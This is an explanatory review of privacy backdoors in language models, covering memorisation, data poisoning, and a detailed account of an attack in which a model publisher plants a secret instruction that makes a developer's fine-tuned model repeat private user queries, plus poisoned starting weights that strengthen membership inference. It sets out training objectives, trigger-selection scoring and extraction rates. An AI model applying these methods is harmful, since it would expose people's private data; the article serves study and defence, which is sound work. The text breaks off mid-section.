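# Backdoor Triggers in Language Models as a Threat to Private Data

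## Backdoors, memorised data and the stages of training

A backdoor in a language model is hidden behaviour that someone plants during training and that stays dormant until a particular input, the trigger, appears. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a topic or some other pattern, and the behaviour it switches on is the payload. Tampering with a model, its data or its code is called a privacy backdoor if it makes the model reveal private data. Many privacy backdoors have a trigger, but some have none, so the term "backdoor" is used a little loosely for them.

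A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, choosing each token using the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token given the text so far. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who can influence training can therefore influence what the model writes. Because training text often includes personal information, they may also be able to influence whose information the model reveals.

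### Four stages, and the private data in each

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step of building an openly released model family. The base models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs and similar material, then on 100 billion tokens weighted towards code, mathematics and question answering, and finally on 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. For the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, these three steps took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, and everything afterwards took about nine days.

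Language models train on trillions of tokens that nobody has read in full, and the web contains a lot of material that its owners would not want copied. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) documents a credit card, a social security number and a driver's licence in one web-scraped dataset, along with 168 confirmed résumés and cover letters, most of which show contact details. The dataset pairs images with captions, so its counts do not apply to the text used to train language models, but it does show that indiscriminate scraping can collect personal data.

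Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, often a private one such as a hospital's discharge letters or a bank's support transcripts. *On Protecting the Data Privacy of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a survey by Yan, Li and colleagues (2024), puts typical fine-tuning sets at a few hundred to a few thousand examples, with medicine and law among the usual subjects. Organisations that fine-tune on confidential records usually start from a model that someone else built.

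Alignment training teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and match human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict those judgements, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of better and worse answers. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, say that the reward model's training data is usually the most sensitive part of the process, because people label it and companies often collect it continuously from their own users. Alignment training is not clearly separate from fine-tuning. Olmo 3, for example, goes through supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement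 learning in sequence, and the last part of its pretraining already includes some instruction data.

Once a model is deployed, its weights stop changing, and the private data at this stage is whatever users enter, such as questions about an illness, contracts or source code. Yan and colleagues note that Samsung staff entered confidential company data into ChatGPT. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six large US developers as of May 2025 and concluded that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Uploaded files could also be used for training. Data entered at deployment can thus become training data for the next model.

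### How a model comes to hold a phone number

Training needs a measure of how badly the model predicts, and the standard one is next-token loss. For a passage $x$ made of tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and a model with weights $\theta$, it is

$$\ell(x;\theta) = -\sum_k \log p_\theta(x_k \mid x_{<k}),$$

where $p_\theta(x_k \mid x_{<k})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, given everything before it. Confident correct predictions cost almost nothing and surprises cost a lot.

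After each batch of text, the training program computes the gradient of the loss, which records how a small change in each weight would raise or lower it. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell,$$

with $\eta$ setting the size of the step. Training repeats this update a great many times.

Suppose a page contains somebody's ten-digit phone number, and each digit is one token. A model that has learned only what phone numbers look like gives each digit a probability of about one in ten. The loss over the number is then about 23 (using natural logarithms), and the model's chance of writing out that exact number is one in ten billion. If the page recurs and repeated updates raise each probability to 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.5 and the chance of writing the full number rises to 60%. Learning that phone numbers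 have ten digits and learning this person's number both lower the loss, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

The second kind of learning is memorisation, in which the model retains a specific training example in a form that someone can reproduce or detect. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) cites earlier findings that memorisation increases with model size, the number of times an example repeats, and the length of the prompt leading up to it.

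Researchers use several tests to decide whether a model has memorised an example. The loosest counts an example as memorised if any prompt can make the model produce it. A more practical test gives the model the start of the example and checks whether it produces the rest. Both can mislead, because a competent model will close an open bracket in a line of code whether or not it ever saw that line. Pappu and colleagues therefore used a counterfactual test, which counts an example as memorised only if the model reproduces it, exactly or within a small edit distance, and a control model trained without it does not. Training a separate control for every example would take too much compute, so they used one fixed control model that had seen none of the examples under test. They also warn against picturing the weights as a store from which anyone can fetch any document. The right prompt can extract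 some examples nearly word for word, but many never come out.

### A harmless backdoor

The weights that store a memorised phone number can also store a rule planted by an attacker. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed this with images. They started from a network that read handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. They copied a portion of its training images, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, and changed the label, so that a marked 1 might be labelled a 5. They then retrained the network on the original and altered images together. Across all 90 pairings of true and false digits, error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of marked images. In the retrained networks they inspected, they found first-layer filters dedicated to detecting the mark.

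A user who tested such a backdoored network on clean images would have found nothing wrong. Backdoors in language models escape notice in the same way, because the model behaves normally on text that doesn't contain the trigger.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless language-model example. A small model learns to name the correct capital city even when the user suggests a wrong one. In a fraction of the training examples, the attacker puts a short meaningless phrase before the question and changes the target answer to agree with the user. After training, if a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima, but it answers Quito when the phrase comes before the question. The phrase is the trigger, the false agreement is the payload, and altering the training examples is poisoning.

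In symbols, let $D_c$ be the clean dataset of questions $x$ and proper answers $y$. The attacker takes some questions, applies a change $\tau$ that inserts the trigger, and pairs each result with an answer $y^*$ of the attacker's choosing:

$$D_p = \{(\tau(x_j),\, y^*_j)\}_{j=1}^{m}.$$

Training on both sets together then looks for weights

$$\theta' = \arg\min_\theta \Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \ell(x,y;\theta) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{(x',y^*)\in D_p} \ell(x',y^*;\theta)\Big],$$

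where $\ell(x,y;\theta)$ is next-token loss counted over the answer. The first sum keeps the model behaving properly on ordinary questions, and the second teaches the payload. The weighting $\lambda$, which Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, include in their benchmark of backdoor attacks, sets how much the payload matters relative to everything else.

The two sums mostly don't conflict, because the trigger hardly ever occurs in normal text. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Privacy of LLMs* that the easiest way to lower the second sum is a shortcut from trigger to payload, which raises the first sum by almost nothing because ordinary inputs never activate it.

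Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model delivers the payload, and clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs it gets right. In Khilar's quiz, a working backdoor has a success rate near 1.00 and leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 0.88.

A success rate can overstate an attack's effect, though, unless it is compared with the rate for the untampered model. In BackdoorLLM's test of a backdoor that flips the verdict on film reviews, Llama-2-7B-Chat (an open model from Meta) already met the attacker's criterion 52% of the time before tampering. BadNets-style poisoning raised that to 100% with the trigger present. The 48-point increase is large, but smaller than the 100% alone would suggest. Leaks need the same comparison, because an untampered model may also reveal some of its training data.

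### Attacks that need no tampering

Three other privacy attacks work on models that nobody has sabotaged, and privacy backdoors often serve to strengthen one of them.

Membership inference decides whether a given record was in the training data. The simplest version uses the model's loss on that record. If the loss is unusually low, meaning the model predicts the record unusually well, the record was probably in the training data. Membership alone can reveal private information. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a medical study of a rare disease, where knowing that someone took part reveals their diagnosis.

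Data extraction recovers the text of training records, as when someone coaxes the phone number out of the model. Attribute inference deduces a personal trait, such as location or age, from text a person wrote. The writer need not appear in the training data at all, since the model works from clues in the text in front of it. (NIST uses the term in an older sense, for working out a missing sensitive detail of a training record.)

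An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, an attacker can send queries and see outputs, but can't see the weights. Some services return probabilities along with the words, which the loss test needs, while others return only words. With white-box access, an attacker can inspect the weights, as anyone who downloads an open model can. NIST defines white-box access more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data and the system's design, and calls the cases in between grey-box.

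Planting a backdoor requires some control over training, but using it may require only an ordinary account, because the trigger is just typed text.

### From a changed output to a leak

An ordinary backdoor changes what a model writes but need not disclose any private data. In Khilar's quiz, the backdoor produces a wrong capital city. One of the BackdoorLLM attacks makes the model refuse to answer. With the BadNets version of this attack, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused in 94.5% of cases with the trigger and 2.5% without it. Such refusals would annoy users but would not expose their data. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on predictive systems accordingly classifies backdoor poisoning as an integrity violation, separate from privacy breaches.

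A backdoor's payload can leak private data only if that data is in the model's weights or its context when the payload runs. Data may be in the weights through ordinary memorisation or because somebody arranged for the model to memorise more of it. A backdoor can therefore lead to a leak in three ways.

One is recall, where the payload is to repeat private text that the model stored during training. Makhlouf and colleagues note that a backdoor can expose individual records when an attacker uses it to set off data extraction. The attacker faces a problem here that did not arise in the quiz. The training objective requires a target answer $y^*$, and an attacker who wants a stranger's phone number cannot supply it. The poisoned examples have to use records the attacker does have to teach the model to repeat training text in general, and this behaviour then has to carry over to records the attacker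 has never seen. How far it carries over has to be tested by experiment. Recall is also limited to the text that the weights hold.

An attacker can also raise that limit by tampering with the starting weights or the training program before the private data arrives, so that later training stores more of each record than it otherwise would. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks around fine-tuning, lists privacy-directed poisoning of models among the threats already present when fine-tuning begins. This kind of tampering may involve no trigger. The victim's own training stores the records, and the attacker later uses membership inference or data extraction, which the tampering has made more effective.

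In the remaining route, the model receives confidential information from a user and the payload passes it on, without any memorisation. Yan and colleagues warn that attackers can use backdoors to steal information a model processes, including personal data and company documents. Protections that act on training records don't address this route. Differential privacy, for instance, limits how much any one training record can affect the trained model, but it doesn't protect a contract that a user pastes into a prompt, because the contract isn't a training record.

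Passing data on requires two things that the other routes do not. The first is a way for the attacker to receive the text, since repeating a secret to the user who typed it reveals nothing new. A model that can browse the web or send messages may provide one. The second is a trigger that victims will set off themselves through what they type. They would rarely type a nonsense phrase known only to the attacker, so a trigger based on a topic would fire more often. The fine-tuning survey describes triggers based on themes, long templates and cues that cross from one language to another. It recommends thinking of a trigger as a condition on the input, of which a fixed string is only the simplest case.

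### Who could plant one

A data contributor controls only some of the training examples. This could be the author of a web page that a crawler collects, a worker hired to label answers, or a user whose chats end up in the next training set. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on detecting backdoors, lists pretraining, instruction tuning and RLHF among the stages where poisoned data can enter. The contributor can vary the number of poisoned examples but cannot set $\lambda$ or see the weights or anybody else's records.

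*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that a few poisoned examples can be effective even in a large dataset. In one experiment, the researchers varied the poisoned share of the training data from 0.1% to 5% and found that success tracked the absolute number of poisoned examples the model had seen, while the share made little difference. This fits the shortcut explanation, since adding clean examples that almost never contain the trigger does little to counter the shortcut. However, the payload was a switch of language, which leaks nothing and is probably easier to teach than a general habit of repeating other people's records. Further training on clean data could also weaken the backdoor.

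A model publisher has much more power because it controls every weight in the model that the victim downloads. It can choose all the training data, set $\lambda$ or edit the weights directly. Gu and colleagues considered this kind of attacker, who could be a contractor hired to do the training or someone who uploads a model to a public repository. The victim will usually train the model further, however, which could remove the backdoor. To test this, Gu and colleagues put a backdoor in a network that recognised US traffic signs and retrained its upper layers on Swedish ones. The backdoor survived but was considerably weaker. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% when the trigger was present, while an equivalent network without a backdoor dropped only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

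Publishers are well placed to make a model memorise more private data in later training, because they set its weights before that training begins. They don't need to see the data during training, but they do need access to the finished model afterwards, either by querying it or by obtaining its weights. Publishers can also supply just an adapter, a small set of extra weights that others attach to a model they already have. Many people share adapters, and the fine-tuning survey counts a poisoned adapter as an attack in its own right.

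A code author controls a training script or model definition that the victim runs, or a library that one of them depends on. NIST treats control of source code as a separate capability and notes that the third-party libraries involved are often open source. The code runs where the private data is, which neither of the other attackers can count on. If the victim's machine is connected to the internet, malicious code could send the data out directly, which is simpler than using a backdoor. Hiding the data in the model becomes useful when the training machine is isolated and only the trained weights leave it. The code author then needs access to those weights or to a service that runs them.

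Real cases of these attacks are scarce. NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over the training process. It lists incidents in which users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot within a day of its release in 2016, spammers tried to mistrain Gmail's filter, and someone misled a malware-scanning service, but none of these was an attempt to extract private data.

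## A trigger phrase that makes a model repeat its fine-tuning data

In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model publisher could plant a backdoor that repeats private records the publisher has never seen. The publisher trains a model to respond to a secret instruction with a user query from its training set, then releases the model. A developer downloads it, fine-tunes it on private conversations and puts the result online. When the publisher sends the online model the secret instruction, it responds with user queries from those conversations. In the best result without inside knowledge of the private data, the attack recovered 76.3% of 5,000 queries word for word.

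A query here is the user's half of a training example, and the response is the half the model should learn to write. The attack targets queries because responses are easy to regenerate. Anyone who has a query can submit it to the deployed service, or to another strong model, and get a usable answer. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a short algebra question, which is simple to answer but practically impossible to guess. In a medical or legal service, users would also describe their own circumstances in their queries. The publisher needs only black-box access to the finished service, and sees the text it produces but not the probabilities.

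### Training a model to repeat queries

The publisher starts with a pretrained model and a dataset $D_1$ of ordinary queries and responses. Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public instruction dataset. For each query $x$ with first word $w$, they added a training example whose input is the secret instruction $Q(w)$, which asks for a training query beginning with $w$, and whose target output is $x$. For example, a query that begins with "What" becomes the target output for $Q(\text{What})$.

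Examples like these reward the model for always producing a query, so it would probably invent one if given an opening word that no query began with. The researchers therefore added examples with absent opening words, where the target is a fixed refusal stating that no such query appeared in the training data. They used 4,432 examples with real opening words and 400 with absent ones, and mixed them with $D_1$ so that the model would still hold a normal conversation. They trained on the backdoor examples for three epochs, or passes through the data. All of these examples use the publisher's own queries, so the payload has to shift to the developer's queries after release, whereas the false agreement in the capital-city quiz stayed the same.

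The second version of the attack adds reinforcement learning to the supervised training. It uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several outputs for the same instruction and training favours those that earn more than the group's average reward. For an absent opening word, the refusal earns 1 and anything else earns 0. For a real one, the reward depends on how closely the output $r$ copies a training query. The program finds the query $x$ that shares the longest run of opening tokens with $r$, taking the shortest such query if several tie, and calls the shared run $p$. Then

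$$\text{reward}(r) = \frac{2\,|p|}{|x| + |r|},$$

where the vertical bars count tokens.

Suppose the training query has 10 tokens, the output has 8, and the first 6 match. The reward is $2 \times 6 / (10 + 8) = 12/18$, or about 0.67. This is the harmonic mean of the share of the query that was copied (60%) and the share of the output that matches (75%). A perfect copy scores 1, while an output whose first token is wrong scores 0 even if every later token is right. A paraphrase gets credit only for the opening tokens it shares with the query. Zhang and colleagues use the same formula, under the name match ratio, to measure how much the finished attack leaks.

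### Choosing the opening words

Opening words let the publisher steer the output, but they don't increase the total amount that leaks. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version with a generic instruction that asks for any training query. With 15,000 outputs from each, the generic version recovered 41.3% of the private queries and the opening-word version 39.6%. But when the researchers asked for queries beginning with a particular word, the average match ratio was only 6.9% for the generic version, compared with 29.8% for the opening-word version. An attacker who wanted one kind of record, such as queries containing pasted web pages, could ask for queries that begin with the characters web pages usually start with.

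The publisher doesn't know how the private queries begin, but people start their requests in fairly few ways. Zhang and colleagues found only 797 different first words in 50,000 queries from Alpaca, another public instruction dataset. They built a public list of 1,386 opening words from 77,666 queries in three datasets. The 15 most common made up 55.2% of the openings, and "What" alone accounted for a tenth. They report that the 50 most common opening words cover 88.5% of the queries in one of their private test sets, taken from the Dolly dataset, and 96.4% in the other, from the Finance dataset.

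However, Dolly was also one of the three datasets behind the public list, so the publisher in the Dolly experiments was guessing from a list that already included the victim's opening words. When the researchers used only the other two datasets, the top 30 words covered 63.6% of Dolly and 44.3% of Finance. These figures are based on fewer words, so they aren't directly comparable, but they are probably a better guide to an attack on an unfamiliar dataset.

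Some words on the public list won't begin any private query, and asking for them produces only refusals or inventions. To weed these out, the publisher sends $Q(w)$ to the service $N$ times and computes a score:

$$\text{score}(w) = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{s}{N}\right) + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{m}{N}.$$

Here $s$ is the number of refusals and $m$ is the number of times the most frequent output appears. The first part of the score is high when the model seldom refuses, and the second is high when it often repeats the same output. Zhang and colleagues expected more repetition when the model was recalling a memorised query than when it was inventing one. They set $\alpha$ to 0.6 and accepted a word if its score was above 0.6.

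Suppose the publisher tries a word 100 times. If the model refuses twice and writes one particular query five times, the score is $0.6 \times 0.98 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.608$, and the word passes. With ten refusals and the same five repeats, the score falls to 0.56 and the word fails. With these settings, the formula simplifies to $m > 1.5\,s$, so a word passes only if a single output appears more than 1.5 times as often as the refusal. A word that never draws a refusal always passes.

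This also explains why accuracy is sensitive to the threshold. When the researchers raised it to 0.65 and kept $\alpha$ unchanged, accuracy on Dolly with one model dropped from 79.0% to 62.5%. At that threshold, a word that draws no refusals still fails unless one output makes up more than an eighth of the samples.

The researchers tested the score on 100 real and 100 absent opening words, so guessing would be right half the time. Models with the supervised backdoor got between 68% and 79.5% right, depending on the model and dataset. Untampered models got between 50% and 63%. Accuracy was typically above 90% for the most frequent opening words. Since those words begin most of the queries, mistakes on the rare ones do little to hinder the attacker.

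### How much the models gave back

Zhang and colleagues ran the attack on two open models from Meta, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and two from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. The number before the B is the number of weights in billions. They fine-tuned each model for five epochs on one of two datasets that stood in for the developer's private data: 5,000 examples from Dolly, which contains general instructions, or 5,000 from Finance, which mixes general instructions with questions about finance. None of the Dolly queries and only 0.28% of the Finance queries also appeared in $D_1$, so a model that only repeated the publisher's data would have scored close to zero.

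The baseline model had no backdoor training but was fine-tuned on the same private data and given the same instruction, so its score measures how much a model without the backdoor leaks in response to that instruction. The table gives the average match ratio, in per cent, when the attacker uses real opening words and draws ten outputs for each opening.

| Model | Private data | Untampered | Supervised backdoor | With reinforcement learning |
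|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Dolly | 11.6 | 25.3 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Finance | 8.9 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dolly | 13.4 | 29.8 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Finance | 18.6 | 40.9 | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly | 14.4 | 43.3 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Finance | 19.5 | 37.6 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Dolly | 18.7 | 49.2 | not run |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Finance | 23.7 | 47.6 | not run |

The supervised backdoor raised the match ratio to between two and three times the baseline. Reinforcement learning raised it slightly for Qwen2.5-7B on both datasets, raised it for Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset but lowered it on the other, and barely changed it for the smallest model. The researchers lacked the computing resources to try reinforcement learning on the largest model. Most of the increase therefore came from the supervised method, which requires only ordinary fine-tuning. Four data-centre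 GPUs were enough for all the experiments.

Within each family, the larger model leaked more, with a higher match ratio on both datasets. The increase on Dolly was large, from 25.3% to 43.3% for Llama and from 29.8% to 49.2% for Qwen. The untampered models also leaked more with size, which agrees with the earlier finding that memorisation grows with model size. Two sizes per family are too few to predict with much confidence how models with several hundred billion weights would behave.

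These averages mix complete copies with partial ones, and they give a rare opening word as much weight as a common one. In the headline figures, a query counts as recovered only if some output reproduced it exactly. For the realistic test, the publisher took between 50 and 300 of the most common words on the public list, discarded those that the score ruled out, and drew 2,000 outputs for each of the rest. The best result was 76.3% of queries recovered, and in many settings 50 words were enough to recover more than half. Using more than 50 words added little, because the common words had already covered most of the data, and it made the outputs less accurate on average.

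The 94.9% figure comes from Qwen2.5-32B under conditions much more favorable to the publisher, who knew every opening word in the private data and how many queries began with each one. The publisher could also draw 200 outputs for every query in the set, or a million in total. The figure is best read as an upper bound on what this kind of instruction can extract from the model.

Zhang and colleagues give the untampered baseline's share of whole queries recovered only for Qwen2.5-7B on Dolly. The backdoored model revealed 39.6% of the queries, while the untampered one revealed 9.1% in one comparison and 5.0% in another, so the backdoor increased the leak roughly four to eight times. These figures aren't directly comparable to the 76.3%, which came from much heavier sampling, because heavier sampling can recover more from an untampered model too. Still, in their charts of the realistic test,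 the backdoored models leak far more than the baseline.

A developer who tested a backdoored model's general abilities before using it would have found nothing wrong. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, every backdoored model scored within one percentage point of its untampered counterpart. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, the backdoored models scored between 2 and 6.3 points higher than their untampered counterparts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training the models to follow the secret instruction may have made them slightly better at following instructions in general.

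### Why the same instruction finds new queries

A chat model reads a conversation as one long text, with special markers to show where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. During fine-tuning, the developer can count the loss on every token or only on the assistant's. If every token counts, the loss for a query $x$ and a response $y$ is

$$\ell = -\sum_k \log p_\theta(x_k \mid x_{<k}) \;-\; \sum_k \log p_\theta(y_k \mid x,\, y_{<k}).$$

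The second sum trains the model to answer, while the first trains it to predict what users write, which is unnecessary for a model that only writes answers. Lowering the first sum stores queries in the weights, just as repeated updates store a phone number.

An outsider can't normally reach those stored queries. Someone with the weights could open a user's turn and have the model continue it with something resembling a training query. But an online service puts a customer's text in the user's turn and lets the model write only in the assistant's. According to Zhang and colleagues, the backdoor gets around this by teaching the model to write in the assistant's turn what it would predict in the user's turn. This works whichever queries the weights hold, so when the developer's fine-tuning replaces the publisher's queries with new ones, the same instruction makes the model produce the new ones.

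Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing the model's predictions in the user's turn with those in its answer. In one example, they looked at which word would follow "Please". Continuing the user's turn directly showed what the fine-tuned model had learned about real queries, with probabilities of 30% for "give", 16% for "provide" and 14% for "summarize". When the untampered model received the secret instruction, its answer put 42% on "give", only 6% on each of the other two, and 12% on "tell", which wasn't among the five most likely words in the learned queries. The backdoored model's answer was much closer to the learned queries, with 32% on "give", 17% on "provide" and 9% on "summarize".

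The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence summarises the gap between two such sets of probabilities, $P$ and $Q$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where the sum runs over possible next words $v$. It is zero only if the two are identical. Between the learned queries and the model's answers, it was 0.61 without the backdoor and 0.11 with it, and the researchers saw the same pattern with several other opening words.

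The exact copies and the position of the errors are better evidence of recall than a close match on the next word, which a model could achieve by learning how users tend to phrase things while still inventing every query. Outputs that departed from the closest training query usually did so within the first few tokens. Once the model had those right, the growing context left fewer alternatives and it tended to finish the query correctly. One output reproduced a query that began with a misspelling of "Transferring".

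In the most direct test of the explanation, Zhang and colleagues removed the first sum from the loss. They fine-tuned the backdoored Qwen2.5-7B on Dolly again but counted loss only on the responses, a practice known as prompt masking. The average match ratio fell from 29.8% to 5.2%, and the ratio for the best of ten outputs for each word fell from 63.5% to 14.3%. With masking, the backdoored model's average was well below the 13.4% of an untampered model fine-tuned with loss on the queries.

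### What happens when the developer does things differently

Neither fine-tuning only an adapter nor compressing the weights gives any real protection. Developers often fine-tune only an adapter, usually with LoRA, because it takes fewer computing resources than updating the whole model. With LoRA, the match ratio on Dolly was 30.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 40.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 29.8% and 43.3% for full fine-tuning. Compressing the weights to eight bits each after fine-tuning, which reduces the resources needed to run a model, left the ratios at 30.2% and 46.3%.

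Safety training made little difference either. Zhang and colleagues added 1,000 examples in which the model refuses attempts to get harmful answers out of it. This cut the success rate of harmful requests from 82% to 32% for Qwen and from 74% to 29% for Llama. The match ratio rose slightly for Qwen, to 33.9%, and fell slightly for Llama, to 39.8%. Llama refused the secret instruction more often, in 11.9% of cases compared with 1.8% before, but an attacker can make up for those refusals by drawing many outputs.

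The publisher also has to know which services run on its model. Many developers name the model they started from. To identify the model when they don't, the researchers planted a second backdoor that makes it give a fixed, meaningless reply to a fixed, meaningless input. After fine-tuning on Dolly, Qwen2.5-7B gave the expected reply 99% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 81% of the time, while models without this backdoor never did. Adding the second backdoor barely changed the match ratio.

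It is less certain how well the attack works on private data that looks nothing like the publisher's. Zhang and colleagues report a test on MATH, a collection of competition problems full of symbols, but their figures for it are identical to those for Finance, which looks like a copying error. Another experiment in the same paper used MATH as the private data for Llama-3.1-8B and gave an average match ratio of 50.9% without any protection. The backdoor therefore probably works on mathematics, but that experiment did not include an untampered model for comparison.

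The researchers also tried defenses aimed at the attack itself. Differential privacy stopped most of the leak but ruined the model's accuracy. Longer fine-tuning made the leak worse, and probing for the trigger worked only against some versions of it.

### What the attack depends on

The attack's main requirement is that the training loss include the queries, and it is hard to say how often it does. Zhang and colleagues call this the default in several open-source training tools, including TRL, Hugging Face's widely used library. In the current version of TRL's *SFT Trainer*, the documented default depends on how the developer formats the data. If each example is a list of messages, the loss includes the user's text unless the developer turns on a setting that restricts it to the assistant's. If each example has separate fields for the prompt and the completion, the trainer leaves the prompt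 out of the loss automatically. Two developers with the same private data and the same tool could therefore end up with very different exposure without intending to.

Many developers mask prompts, which means leaving them out of the loss. *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Huerta-Enochian and Ko, 2024) described the practice as common, and the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) says that the Polish model's developers masked user instructions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends masking partly because loss on prompts can make a model memorise them. But Huerta-Enochian and Ko found that when the training responses were short, giving the prompt a small weight in the loss improved scores on multiple-choice and short-answer tests. With a small weight, a model would presumably memorise queries less firmly than with a full one, but it would still memorise them to some extent.

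Masking also doesn't remove the private text from training entirely. As *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) explains, the model still reads the masked input to predict the response, so the input still affects how the weights change. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested masking against a related attack, in which the attacker poisons the fine-tuning data but leaves the starting model alone. On mathematics questions with a Qwen2.5-7B model, masking cut the share of queries that came back nearly word for word from 6.48% to 1.70%, compared with 1.19% for an unpoisoned model with masking. The attack kept only a small advantage.

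The attack also requires heavy sampling. At 2,000 outputs for each of 50 opening words, an attacker needs up to 100,000 outputs to recover a few thousand queries. An attacker with an ordinary paid account can afford this, but a small service might well notice it or have usage limits that slow it down.

The attacker ends up with a mix of real and invented queries. Zhang and colleagues could tell them apart because they had the private dataset, but a real attacker has only clues, such as how often an output repeats. An attacker who wants to copy a company's training set to build a rival model can still use plausible invented questions, but one who wants to know what a particular customer asked would need to be sure that the question was real.

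A model may also reproduce short queries by guessing them. Furukawa and Oprea point out that queries in the Finance dataset average 12 tokens, compared with 64 and 170 in the mathematics and coding datasets they used, and that models produce similar text even before fine-tuning. The dataset is also public, so the models may have seen similar text earlier in training. Zhang and colleagues' untampered baseline doesn't show how much guessing contributes, because those models often failed by writing an answer instead of the requested query or by starting with the wrong word. A better control would be a model that has the backdoor but hasn't learned the private queries. The masked run on Dolly comes close, and its match ratio of 5.2% suggests that guessing explains only a small part of the result there, but there is no equivalent run for Finance.

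Furukawa and Oprea got far lower figures than the headline ones when they ran the attack themselves, which is the strongest reason for caution about the headline results. They used it as a comparison for their own attack, on four models and three datasets, including Finance. It recovered between 0.2% and 5.7% of the queries, even though they accepted near-copies as well as exact ones. In six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, it recovered less than they recovered from an untampered model with the same fine-tuning.

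Their conditions were harder. They drew about 100 outputs per cue where Zhang and colleagues drew 2,000, fine-tuned for three epochs instead of five, and started from models that had already been through instruction training. The number of outputs matters, since the yield of Furukawa and Oprea's own attack on one model rose from 6.5% to 19.3% when they drew ten times as many. Fewer epochs would also reduce the leak, because longer training increased it. These differences could account for much of the gap, but no experiment has separated them. The 76.3% is therefore good evidence that a publisher can recover most of a fine-tuning set when conditions suit the attack, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much data a typical developer stands to lose.

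How well the attack works also depends on the kind of private data. An instruction that asks for queries by their opening word suits natural sentences, because the first few words help predict the rest. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks of this type fail on random strings such as access keys.

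## Poisoned starting weights that make fine-tuning leak more

A publisher that already has a record can test whether the developer trained on it by submitting it to the finished model and checking whether the loss is unusually low. This is ordinary membership inference, and it needs no secret instruction. The publisher can also prepare the starting weights so that the test gives a clearer result. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) did this to a small language model in *Privacy Backdoors* and raised the share of training records that the loss test could identify from 4.9% to 87.4%.

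In these attacks, the attacker queries the model with the suspected record itself instead of a trigger phrase. The attacker could be a company that suspects a rival of fine-tuning on its documents, or someone who wants to know whether a particular patient's letter is in a hospital's training set. Researchers had already strengthened membership inference by adding poisoned examples to the victim's training data, which requires access to that data. Here the publisher alters only the model's weights before release, and the developer then fine-tunes on clean data.

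The percentages above are true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate, meaning the share of members an attack identifies when it mislabels 1% of non-members as members. The false positive limit matters because an attacker could otherwise identify every member by labeling everything a member.

### Moving the loss before release

The plain loss test is weak for two reasons. Fine-tuning on one set of discharge letters makes a model better at predicting discharge letters in general, so the loss also drops for letters outside that set. Some letters are also easier to predict than others, and a formulaic one can have a low loss even if the model wasn't trained on it.

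To get around this, the publisher gathers a set of target records $D_t$, which it will ask about later, and a set of ordinary text $D_a$, which keeps the model useful. It then takes an existing pretrained model and trains it to minimise

$$\frac{\alpha}{|D_a|}\sum_{x\in D_a}\ell(x;\theta)\;\pm\;\frac{1-\alpha}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}\ell(x;\theta),$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much ordinary performance matters relative to the tampering. With a minus sign, training raises the loss on the targets. With a plus sign, it lowers it.

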